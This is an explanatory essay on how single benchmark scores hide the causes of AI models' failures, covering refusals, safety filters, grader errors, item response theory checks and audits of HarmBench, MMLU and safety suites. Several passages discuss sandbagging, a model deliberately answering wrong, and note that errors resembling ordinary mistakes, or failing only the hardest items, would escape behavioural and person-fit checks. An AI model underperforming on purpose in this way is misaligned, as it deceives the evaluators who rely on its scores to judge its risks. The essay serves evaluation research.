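# What aggregate AI benchmark scores conceal about the causes of poor performance

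## What a benchmark score adds together

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking them, which developers, researchers and regulators use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, and that can also operate software if someone connects them to it. The published result is usually one number, the share of the tasks that the model got right. A low number can mean that the model can't do the tasks, which is how people tend to read it, but a model can also fail a task because the answer key was wrong, it ran out of time, a safety filter stopped its answer or it declined to answer. All of these failures lower the score in the same way.

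Three parts produce that number. An *item* is one question or task with its own success criterion, such as a sum to work out or a software bug to fix. A *grader* decides whether the model met the criterion. It may be a few lines of code that compare the answer with a key, a second model with a marking scheme, or a person. The *harness* is the software around the model. It presents the items, supplies tools, enforces limits and stores a *transcript*, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* splits the harness in two. One part runs the items and collects the grades, and the other carries out the model's commands so that it can act. A test of an "agent" therefore always tests the model and the second part of the harness together.

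Write $y_i = 1$ if the grader passes the model on item $i$, and $y_i = 0$ if it doesn't. Over $N$ items the usual score is the mean:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

NIST, the United States standards agency, notes in its report AI 800-3 that this one figure can measure either how well the model does on these particular items or how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them. In the second case, the items are a sample, and a score of 60% on 100 items has a standard error of about 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100). That margin accounts for luck in the choice of items but not for doubt about why an item was scored 0, because the sum doesn't include the reasons.

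### Two models that score 60

Suppose two models take the same 100-item test. The first answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The second answers 62 items, gets 60 of them right, and declines the other 38. Both score 60%.

The difference between the two models matters to a buyer who wants one to answer customers' tax questions. Two in five of the first model's answers are wrong, and nothing marks which ones, so somebody has to check them all. The second model gets 2 of its 62 answers wrong, about 3%, and leaves 38 questions for a human. The mean counts both wrong and missing answers as zero, which is appropriate only where catching wrong answers takes no effort.

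The first model's 40 errors are more useful to a researcher who wants to know what the models have learned. If the items are sound, each error is a failed attempt, and the researcher can look for what the failures have in common. If the second model had answered the 38 items it left blank, it might have got none right or all of them, so its capability on the test lies anywhere between 60 and 98.

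If the items test skill at breaking into computer networks, someone deciding whether a model is dangerous needs an upper limit on that skill. The first model's score of 60 could be that limit, because it attempted every item and failed 40 (assuming it wasn't failing on purpose). The second model's 60 is closer to a lower limit. If it declined those 38 items because of their content, rewording the request or training it a little further might recover the answers, but neither would help if it declined because it didn't know them.

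### What can produce a zero

The declined items are only one way for a zero to mislead. The possible causes, roughly sorted by where they lie, are these:

| Cause | What happened on the item | What it is a fact about |
|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | The model attempted the task and lacked the skill or knowledge | The model |
| Faulty item, grader or harness | The question was unanswerable as written, the grader rejected a good answer, or the software broke | The test |
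| Too small a budget | The model hit a limit on time, text or attempts before it finished | Mostly the test |
| Refusal | The model declined the task because of its content | The model |
| Block | A separate safety classifier stopped the request or the answer | The system around the model |
| Abstention | The model gave no answer because it was unsure, or because the question has none | The model, and sometimes the item |
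| Stopping early | The model gave up, or declared the task finished, with budget left | Mostly the model |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately did worse than it could | The model |

The faults in the second row can be large. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key held "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some items had a random element which made an exact reproduction impossible. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. (Anthropic made both changes before it reported the new figure, so there is no telling how many of the 53 points came from each. It was also correcting a test of its own product, which is a reason to want the details,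 though the rounding error speaks for itself.)

Some zeros occur only when a fault in the test combines with a trait in the model, such as how literally it takes instructions. The same guide describes items from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions to the letter therefore failed, while models that ignored them did better.

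The budget row is marked "mostly" the test because a model that needs ten times as much text as its rivals to reach an answer does differ from them. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) include limits on text and queries, along with tools and settings, in an evaluation's "operational context", and ask evaluators to specify all of these. A score of zero under a tight limit supports a claim only about the model's performance under that limit.

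Blocks raise a harder question because what counts as "the model" is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to each candidate for the next token. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the prompt wording, the method of picking a token from the scores, and the filters on inputs and outputs. Their rule of thumb is that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that every evaluation holds it fixed. A block is therefore a fact about the product for a customer who can only get the model with its classifier attached, but a fact about one test run for the developer, who can switch the classifier off.

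Chance also causes some failures. A model that has a 75% chance of solving an item will fail it on a quarter of single runs. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement (2026)* therefore treats one failed item as an observation and makes a diagnosis only after similar items show the same pattern. This helps rule out chance failures, but it doesn't separate persistent causes from one another, because refusals and grading errors can recur as consistently as failures from a lack of knowledge.

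### Capability, performance and propensity

Sorting these causes further requires three terms. *Performance* is what the model did on these items under these conditions. *Capability* is what it would reliably succeed at if directed at the task. *Propensity* is what it tends to do.

The distinction between performance and capability comes from cognitive science, where Noam Chomsky applied it to human language and called capability "competence". Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make more mistakes in a badly lit room than in a bright one, but his expertise is the same in both. Language models are very sensitive to test conditions. A change in the prompt, or in how the software splits text into tokens, can raise a score without changing the model.

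Propensity differs from capability in a way that has a mathematical form. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in item response theory, the branch of statistics that predicts each pass or fail from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties:

$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta - b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

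Here $\theta$ is the model's capability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ sets how sharply the chance of success climbs as $\theta$ passes $b_i$. The curve only ever rises, so more capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

$$P(y_i = 1) = A_i\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta - b_{l,i})\big)\,\sigma\big(a_i(b_{u,i} - \theta)\big)$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of a tendency, and success is likely only inside a band between $b_{l,i}$ and $b_{u,i}$ ($A_i$ rescales the peak to 1, and the full version also sharpens the slopes of narrow bands). As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the first one. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too cautious takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, so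 both fail the item, even though either might do the arithmetic correctly.

One of the tendencies they measure, ultracrepidarianism, is directly relevant to the second model in the example above. It is the readiness to answer questions about things one doesn't know, and its opposite is prudence. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that earlier work, estimates of this tendency made a difference to predictions on benchmarks such as TimeQA and MentalQA, where half the questions can't be answered from the supplied passage. In other settings, a given tendency may be irrelevant. The measuring instruments are also new. The battery covers 28 propensities, and a second language model judged its items without seeing the intended bands. The model gave exactly the intended limits for 30.5% of the items, and limits within one step at both ends of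 the band, on a seven-level scale, for 83.2%. This checked the items' labels but did not measure any AI system's propensities.

### What it takes to have a capability

The definition of capability above includes the condition "if the model were directed at the task", which some researchers leave out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives? (2026)* sorts tasks by the probability that the model solves them within a computing budget. Tasks with a probability close to zero count as out of reach, and tasks above a chosen threshold count as reliably solvable, which excludes lucky guesses. This is easy to measure, but a model that refuses a task every time also has a success probability close to zero, so the task is classified as out of reach. *The Master Key Hypothesis (2026)* requires average performance clearly above a baseline, across varied questions and prompts. It then adds a distinction that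 the average can't make, between *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and *absent* ones, which need training.

Harding and Sharadin arrive at their "if" by repairing simpler proposals. One success isn't enough, because a program that picks every word at random would eventually produce any given correct answer, so they require success across a range of questions. They also can't require reliable success under one particular set of conditions, because of Kevin's bad lighting. This suggests a view they take to be the working assumption in machine learning, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under *some* set of background conditions.

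A model can also answer correctly without using the ability being tested. If a model is told to output 57 whatever it is asked, it will get 23 + 34 right, but its answer is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin cite a real example from work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as counting shared words, and did worse on items designed so that those shortcuts fail.

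Under the conditional analysis, therefore, a model is able to do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X across questions when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. Being directed at X in this sense is called "trying" for short, but the analysis does not assume that models have a will.

"Trying" then needs a test, and theirs is behavioural. An output counts as an attempt at X if it meets two conditions:

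- It changes when the input changes in a way that matters to X. For addition, replace 23 with 24 and the answer should move.
- It stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't matter. Replace "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" and the answer should stay put.

A model told to output 57 fails the first condition, and one that picks a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A wrong answer can meet both conditions, which is essential because otherwise no model could count as trying and failing.

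To test for a capability, an evaluator runs many questions under each of several sets of background conditions, discards every output that fails the test for trying, and measures the success rate among the rest. If that rate is reliably high under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

This analysis gives different success rates for the two models that scored 60. The first model's wrong answers presumably change when the questions change, so all 100 outputs count and its rate is 60%. The second model's 38 blanks are excluded because a stock reply such as "I can't help with that" stays the same when the numbers in the question change. That leaves 60 successes in 62 attempts, or 97%.

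It also clarifies what safety measures do. Developers commonly train models on human judgements of which answers are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most harmful capabilities, this makes the model try less often without changing how well it does when it tries. Their evidence is that the training changes the model relatively little, that further training easily undoes it, and that adversarial prompts get around it. A perfect content filter, by contrast, would remove the capability from the combined system of model and filter but only mask it in the model.

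"Cannot" and "will not" depend on some account of this kind because both are claims about an attempt that did not take place. A refused item scores zero whether the model would have succeeded or failed had it tried. On a pure success-rate definition, the two words mean the same thing. On the "some conditions" view they differ, but there is no principled way to exclude a prompt that simply contains the answer. On the conditional account, a model *cannot* do X if it tries and fails under every set of conditions, and *will not* do X if it would succeed but doesn't try. Inability is harder to establish than ability, because an evaluator would have to rule out every set of conditions to show that a model can't do X, while one favourable set is enough to show that it can.

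### Objections to the analysis

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several difficulties. For some tasks, every change to the input matters (in translation, nearly any rewording changes the correct output), so the second condition cannot be applied. The same behaviour can also have more than one explanation, and this is a bigger problem for an opaque program than for a person, whose mind an observer can assume is roughly like other minds. They accept that some cases will require examining the model's internal computation.

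Discarding the declined items worries me most when it produces a score like 60 out of 62. If the second model declined 38 items because it didn't know the answers, discarding them removes the evidence of its ignorance, and the resulting 97% success rate covers only the items it found easy. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming a capability when a model tries only a narrow range of questions, but they don't specify how narrow is too narrow, and the behavioural test cannot distinguish a refusal over content from an honest "I don't know".

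An older objection comes from the philosophy of action, where Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised it against conditional accounts of human ability. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed *if* it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin adapt a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues: a model can do X only if some action is practically available to it such that, if it tried that action, it would typically end up doing X. They measure practical availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. This gives the right answer when training is perfect, but it makes capability depend partly on propensity, which is how likely a model is to do something. When training is less than perfect, the definition therefore blurs the distinction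 between a model that is very unlikely to do something and one that cannot do it.

A separate dispute is about how reliably a system must succeed to count as having a capability. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, discusses Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Many philosophers deny that she is able to hit it, because she doesn't control the result. Mandelkern argues that if she tries at 3 pm and hits, then she was able to hit it at 3 pm. He grants that one hit doesn't show that she can hit bullseyes in general. Benchmark claims are nearly always about general ability, so his argument doesn't remove the need for reliability. A single success may still matter when the task is dangerous, and Harding and Sharadin allow that for some harmful capabilities, one success anywhere is cause for concern.

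Sandbagging is the hardest case for the behavioural test. Suppose a model works out each sum and then reports one more than the total. It answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, and still answers 58 when the first question is reworded. The model meets both conditions for trying to add, but every answer is wrong, so the test counts it as unable to add under those circumstances. The definition behind the test handles this case better, because "add, then add one" fits the answers more closely than "add" does, and anyone who read a page of them would notice. A model whose deliberate errors resembled ordinary mistakes would leave no such pattern. An evaluator would need evidence beyond those answers to distinguish it from a weak model, either from its internal workings or from a change in circumstances that led it to answer correctly.

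## Testing whether one number fits the results

A score of 60% on a reasoning test is evidence of how well a model reasons only if the items draw on the same ability. If half of them depend mostly on recall, weak reasoning and gaps in knowledge can produce the same low score. Psychologists developed checks for this problem in exams and personality questionnaires. Applying those checks to a benchmark requires little more than a record of which items each model passed or failed.

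### Construct validity

Psychologists call an attribute that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning ability or honesty, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the construct it was designed to measure. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that passed 430 of 500 questions. Anyone who concludes that the model "has strong reasoning ability" also expects it to do well on differently worded questions, in other task formats and in real use, but the 430 passes aren't evidence that it will.

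In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed gathering the evidence indirectly. A theory of the construct predicts how it relates to particular tasks, to the processes that produce the answers and to outside criteria, and researchers check as many of these predictions as they can. This web of predictions is called a *nomological network*. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows why the test items alone are not enough. A run of correct answers to legal questions fits both "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about a supplied text". The two descriptions predict different results only when someone asks the model for a memo that cites current law.

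In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. The causal requirement matters for language models because large, heavily trained models tend to be better at nearly everything. A history quiz would therefore predict their algebra scores quite well. But knowing one subject doesn't produce correct answers in the other, so the condition rules out the quiz as a measure of algebra.

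Benchmark designers often stop well short of either standard. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and gave the remaining 522 to 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Some 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (These are judgement calls. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.)

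The review found that about 61% of the benchmarks defined their subject as a composite of several abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately. They also warn about skills that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. For example, about 21% of the benchmarks require a specific output format, so a model can solve the problem and still fail the item by formatting the answer badly. They recommend testing the incidental skill by itself or allowing retries.

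### One ability or several

Item response theory turns "the items draw on one ability" into an equation that data can contradict. This is the rising curve of the previous section, with a subscript $m$ added for the model that takes the test:

$$P(y_{mi} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

As before, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$, its *discrimination*, sets the steepness of the curve. Only the ability $\theta_m$ differs between models. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if $a_i = 1$, 88% if $a_i = 2$ and 52% if $a_i = 0.1$, so an item with very low discrimination hardly separates strong models from weak ones.

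Statisticians call this the two-parameter model, after $a_i$ and $b_i$. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a minimum probability of passing, because an AI system that guesses on four-option questions will pass about a quarter of them.

To fit any of these, a researcher takes a table of passes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each item, and searches for the values that make those results most probable. The usual method assumes *local independence*, which means that among models of equal ability, passing one item doesn't make passing another more likely. The fitted ability differs from the share of items passed because some items count for more than others. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that many low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys. Such items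 have little weight in an IRT estimate but count as much as any other item in a plain average.

If several abilities matter, each model gets several values of $\theta$:

$$P(y_{mi} = 1) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{ik}(\theta_{mk} - b_{ik})\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of latent dimensions, the unobserved axes along which models differ. $\theta_{mk}$ is model $m$'s position on dimension $k$, $a_{ik}$ is how much item $i$ depends on that dimension, and $b_{ik}$ is the item's difficulty on it. If $a_{ik}$ is zero, dimension $k$ has no effect on that item. Because the terms add up, strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. This fits questions that a model could answer by either recall or reasoning better than questions that require both.

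Researchers fit this equation in two ways. In an *exploratory* fit, every item may depend on every dimension, and the researcher then guesses what the dimensions mean. In a *confirmatory* fit, the researcher assigns each item to a named dimension beforehand and can then find that the assignment fits the data poorly.

Suppose a test has 50 arithmetic items and 50 history items. Each item depends only on its own subject, with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Three models take it, and the expected results are these:

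| Model | Arithmetic ability | History ability | Arithmetic passes | History passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic specialist | 1.4 | −0.4 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| History specialist | −0.4 | 1.4 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The two specialists have opposite strengths and weaknesses but the same total score. A one-dimensional Rasch model assigns all three models an ability of 0.4 and predicts a 60% chance of passing every item, which is correct only for the generalist. More arithmetic training would raise the history specialist's score substantially, but a developer who saw only the total of 60 would have no reason to choose that training.

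### Three checks

The quickest check is to look at how the items correlate. Across a large and varied set of models, the arithmetic items in the example would correlate strongly with one another, as would the history items, but correlations between the two groups would be weaker. The *eigenvalues* of the table of correlations measure how much of the variation lies along each of several uncorrelated axes, in descending order. Chance alone also produces some fairly large eigenvalues, so the researcher simulates random tables of results with the same size and pass rates, and counts only the eigenvalues that exceed the simulated ones. If the results reflect one ability plus noise, only one eigenvalue should count. The method is rough, because items that share an ability but differ in difficulty can also correlate unevenly.

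Prediction is a stronger test. The researcher hides part of the table, often a fifth, fits versions with one dimension and with several to the rest, and compares how well they predict the hidden results. The results must be hidden because a version with more dimensions can more easily match the data it was fitted to. The usual measure is *log-loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the fitted version gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. Perfect predictions score 0, and giving every result a 50% chance scores 0.693. For the arithmetic specialist, a flat prediction of 60% gives a log-loss of 0.67, hardly better than predicting 50%. Predictions of 80% on arithmetic and 40% on history give 0.59. Both versions predict the total of 60 exactly, so the total can't show that the single number fits badly.

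*Differential item functioning* brings in something that isn't in the table, such as which company built each model. If an item measures only one ability, equally able models should have the same chance of passing it, whoever made them. The researcher sorts models into bands of similar estimated ability and compares groups within each band. For item $i$ the Mantel-Haenszel statistic combines the bands into one odds ratio:

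$$\hat{\alpha}_i = \frac{\sum_s A_{is}D_{is}/N_{is}}{\sum_s B_{is}C_{is}/N_{is}}$$

In band $s$, $A$ and $B$ count the passes and failures of one developer's models, $C$ and $D$ count those of the other's, and $N$ is the number of models. If there is only one band, and eight of ten models from one developer and four of ten from the other pass, the ratio is (8 × 6) / (2 × 4) = 6. A value near 1 means little or no difference. One developer's models may be better overall without triggering a flag, because the comparison is between models of equal estimated ability. A flag means that something other than estimated ability affects whether models pass the item, and finding out what takes further work.

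### The case for one number

A single number per model predicts scores on whole benchmarks well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-parameter curve by treating each benchmark as a single item, so one capability value per model had to predict its score on every benchmark. The study, by Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability values also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's measure of task length.

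Epoch publishes a continuously updated index based on this method. Epoch's follow-up post, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for variation that the single number misses. It used principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the benchmark scores that account for as much variation as possible. The first sum captured about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

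In the remainder, only one component came close to exceeding what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer, and negative weights to video questions and very hard mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues saw something similar in their prediction errors. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability value implied, while several Claude models did worse than implied on a benchmark that uses images.

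Epoch describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would dominate. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not also produce exceptional mathematical ability. In that world, the general index would still be a good predictor, but it would fail Borsboom's condition because no single attribute would cause the scores.

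The half-share of variance may be too high. Many models have no score on many benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps with values from the five nearest neighbours in the data, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Still, other researchers have also found strong links between benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They concluded that current reporting underestimates how closely the benchmarks are related, though they also found violations of local independence among the items. Hofmann and colleagues tried multidimensional statistical models for tracking an AI model's progress during training, and got worse results than with one ability per benchmark.

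None of this shows why a given model failed. A latent dimension describes how models differ from one another, so a cause that affects every model alike, such as a wrong answer key, doesn't appear on it. A cause that lowers all of one model's scores does appear, but as low ability. For example, suppose a model with an ability of 1.4 would pass 80% of the items on each of ten benchmarks. If a safety filter blocked a quarter of its answers at random, it would score 60% on each. The one-number account would predict all ten scores exactly with an ability of 0.4, and so would wrongly attribute the filter's effect to lower ability.

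Item-level results would offer a hint in this case, because the filter stops answers to easy items as often as answers to hard ones, whereas a weak model fails mostly on the hard ones. *Person-fit* statistics measure how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used them, among other tools, to detect changes in a model's behaviour. They would not flag a model that deliberately failed only the hardest items, because its pattern would be ordinary.

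### HarmBench: refusing and not remembering

Safety benchmarks are a good place to apply the three checks, because their scores combine behaviours that need not occur together. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed HELM Safety, a leaderboard run from Stanford. It examined whether one attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain the scores on the four datasets that seem to target it. On three of them, models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

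HarmBench prompts models to produce harmful material, and a model passes an item by not complying. The audit covered 398 items. Of these, 199 were direct requests, 99 placed the request in a longer context and 100 asked for copyrighted text. Two language models graded the answers from 81 models, and an answer passed only if both graders gave it full marks.

Several eigenvalues exceeded the random-data line, where one attribute plus noise should have left only one. Predictions for hidden results pointed the same way:

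| Fitted version | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Exploratory two-parameter | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Direct, contextual and copyright items as named factors | 3 | 0.258 |
| Seven named harm topics | 7 | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single score. Rasch is a special case of the two-parameter model, yet it predicted far better here, so something probably went wrong with the one-dimensional two-parameter fit. The fairer comparison is between Rasch's 0.322 and the three-factor model's 0.258. Rasch gave the actual results an average probability (geometric mean) of about 72%, and the three-factor model gave them about 77%. This gain is moderate but consistent, since the three-factor model predicted better in all five random splits of the data,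 from every one of twenty starting points. Seven factors predicted barely better than three, so the analysis rejects one dimension but doesn't establish the true number.

The copyright items fit least well with the others. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on contextual requests, but the copyright factor correlated with these two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends mostly on whether it memorised them in training, so a model that never learned the words can pass without refusing anything.

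They then removed the copyright items and compared one dimension with two on the rest. The log-loss fell from 0.293 with one dimension to 0.278 with two, and it again fell in all five divisions of the data. This gain is much smaller than the one with the copyright items included, although the two comparisons use different baselines and are only roughly comparable. Most of the trouble with HarmBench's single score therefore seems to come from the copyright items, which are a quarter of the total. A single refusal score would be a tolerable approximation for the other three quarters.

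To test for differential item functioning, the audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. When it matched the models on a single refusal score, 13 of the 398 items still separated the two companies by more than chance would explain. When it used separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright items, only one did. A second statistical method flagged 17 items with the single score and 2 with the separate scores. The simplest reading is that the companies' models have different profiles across the three kinds of item, so the single score matched models that weren't alike. However, the separate scores are calculated from the same items being tested and can hide a real difference between developers, so Stewart and colleagues don't claim that such differences are absent. Models available only through their makers' services passed 77.6% of the items and downloadable ones passed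 50.7%, but comparing these two groups flagged no items, which illustrates that the method tests for something other than a gap in average scores.

The sample limits how far these results generalize. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so the 81 models are not 81 independent test-takers, and there were about five times as many items as models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that AI benchmark data often differs from the human exam data for which standard IRT methods were designed. Any bias in the audit's two graders would also affect its results, which depend on a strict pass mark and cover only one release of one leaderboard.

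Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a broader study. They fitted IRT models to answers from 192 AI models on more than 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks. The results fell into clusters for strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context, and no single safety ability summarised them.

### MMLU: a single score that nearly fits

MMLU is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects, and for years developers quoted its average as a measure of general capability. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) use about 14 million responses from 1,000 downloadable models to argue that it mostly measures recall of facts rather than reasoning. They present real evidence against a single number, but it is much weaker than their conclusion about recall.

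They gave each model one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for all other subjects, following MMLU's own division. Across models, the two abilities correlated at 0.965. Two abilities predicted hidden responses better than one, and with this much data the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the improvement was small. It totaled 243.6 units of log-loss over 703,696 responses, or about 0.0003 per response, compared with 0.064 for HarmBench. For 83.5% of models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The total score misleads developers of the exceptions, which were mainly models tuned for reasoning. Qwen2-72B, for example, had a STEM ability 0.88 higher than its ability in other subjects.

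To test the claim about recall, Paquin and Jain extracted nine features from the wording of each question and checked whether they predict difficulty in the same way in STEM and in other subjects. One feature clearly differs, since a high density of names and other specific entities goes with harder questions in STEM but makes no difference elsewhere. The other eight contrasts did not survive the strictest corrections, and the joint test of all nine was marginal (p = 0.060). Together the features explained under 4% of the variation in difficulty, which is weak evidence about what MMLU as a whole measures. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which fits a general trait alongside separate traits for each domain, also suggests that MMLU may need more than one general trait, so the question remains open.

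Paquin and Jain also measured how much someone choosing a model for scientific work loses by relying on the total score. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best in STEM. When they grouped whole subjects at random into blocks the size of STEM, the figure was 22.4%. So that user does lose something, but a user who cared about any other group of subjects that size would lose about as much.

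The most useful results for tracing a failure concern single questions. With models from Meta's Llama family as the reference, between 30% and 45% of the questions showed differential functioning for the Yi, Mixtral and Solar families. This means that equally able models from different families often fail different questions, even though the test's two halves correlate almost perfectly. Faulty questions also look like hard ones. An earlier re-check of 5,984 of the questions had found errors in 374, and the average fitted difficulty of those was 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. IRT uses only passes and failures, so it cannot distinguish a question that strong models get "wrong" because of a bad answer key from one that few of them can solve.

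### Safety scores that reward inability

Inability can raise a score as well as lower it. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 downloadable language models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions between them. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, had used six of the benchmarks to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. The fit received no information about which was which. Two dimensions dominated each time Ai2 repeated the analysis, and it named them general reasoning and safety after the benchmarks that lined up with them. A selection of the correlations between benchmark scores and the two dimensions shows the pattern:

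| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in the style of MMLU | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | Resistance to prompts designed to defeat safety training | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| HarmBench | Not complying with harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
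| WMDP | Not supplying dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of the "safety" dimension is arbitrary, so the minus signs beside WildJailbreak and HarmBench are not a mistake, even though they place models that resist harmful requests at the low end. If every ability, discrimination and difficulty on the dimension changes sign, $a_{ik}(\theta_{mk} - b_{ik})$ keeps its value and so does every prediction. The informative results are the strength of the correlation and the fact that the two benchmarks lie at the same end.

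BBQ was designed as a safety benchmark, but its scores follow reasoning ability almost completely. One of its questions concerns a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. A model that loses track of who is who will fail it, whatever the model has learned about old people and technology. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect poor reading comprehension, in which case more training against bias would address the wrong problem.

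WMDP is the clearest case of a score that rises with inability. Its questions test knowledge that could help someone misuse a biological agent or break into a computer system. In Ai2's safety suite, a model succeeds by refusing or failing to provide that knowledge. Stronger reasoners therefore score lower (a correlation of −0.89), and the score has no significant relation to the safety dimension. A model that knows the answer but withholds it gets the same mark as one that never learned the biology. An answer cut short by a token limit would presumably also count as a success.

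Ignorance does protect against some kinds of misuse. A model that doesn't know how to culture a pathogen can't explain it, even when given a clever prompt that would get around a refusal. But a developer who mistakes the resulting score for evidence of trained restraint might expect the next, more capable model to be just as safe, even though its training is likely to supply the missing knowledge.

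Ai2 found that HarmBench's copyright items lean towards general reasoning, while its direct and contextual requests lean towards safety. It is reassuring that the HarmBench audit, an independent analysis using a partly different set of models, also separated the copyright items from the rest.

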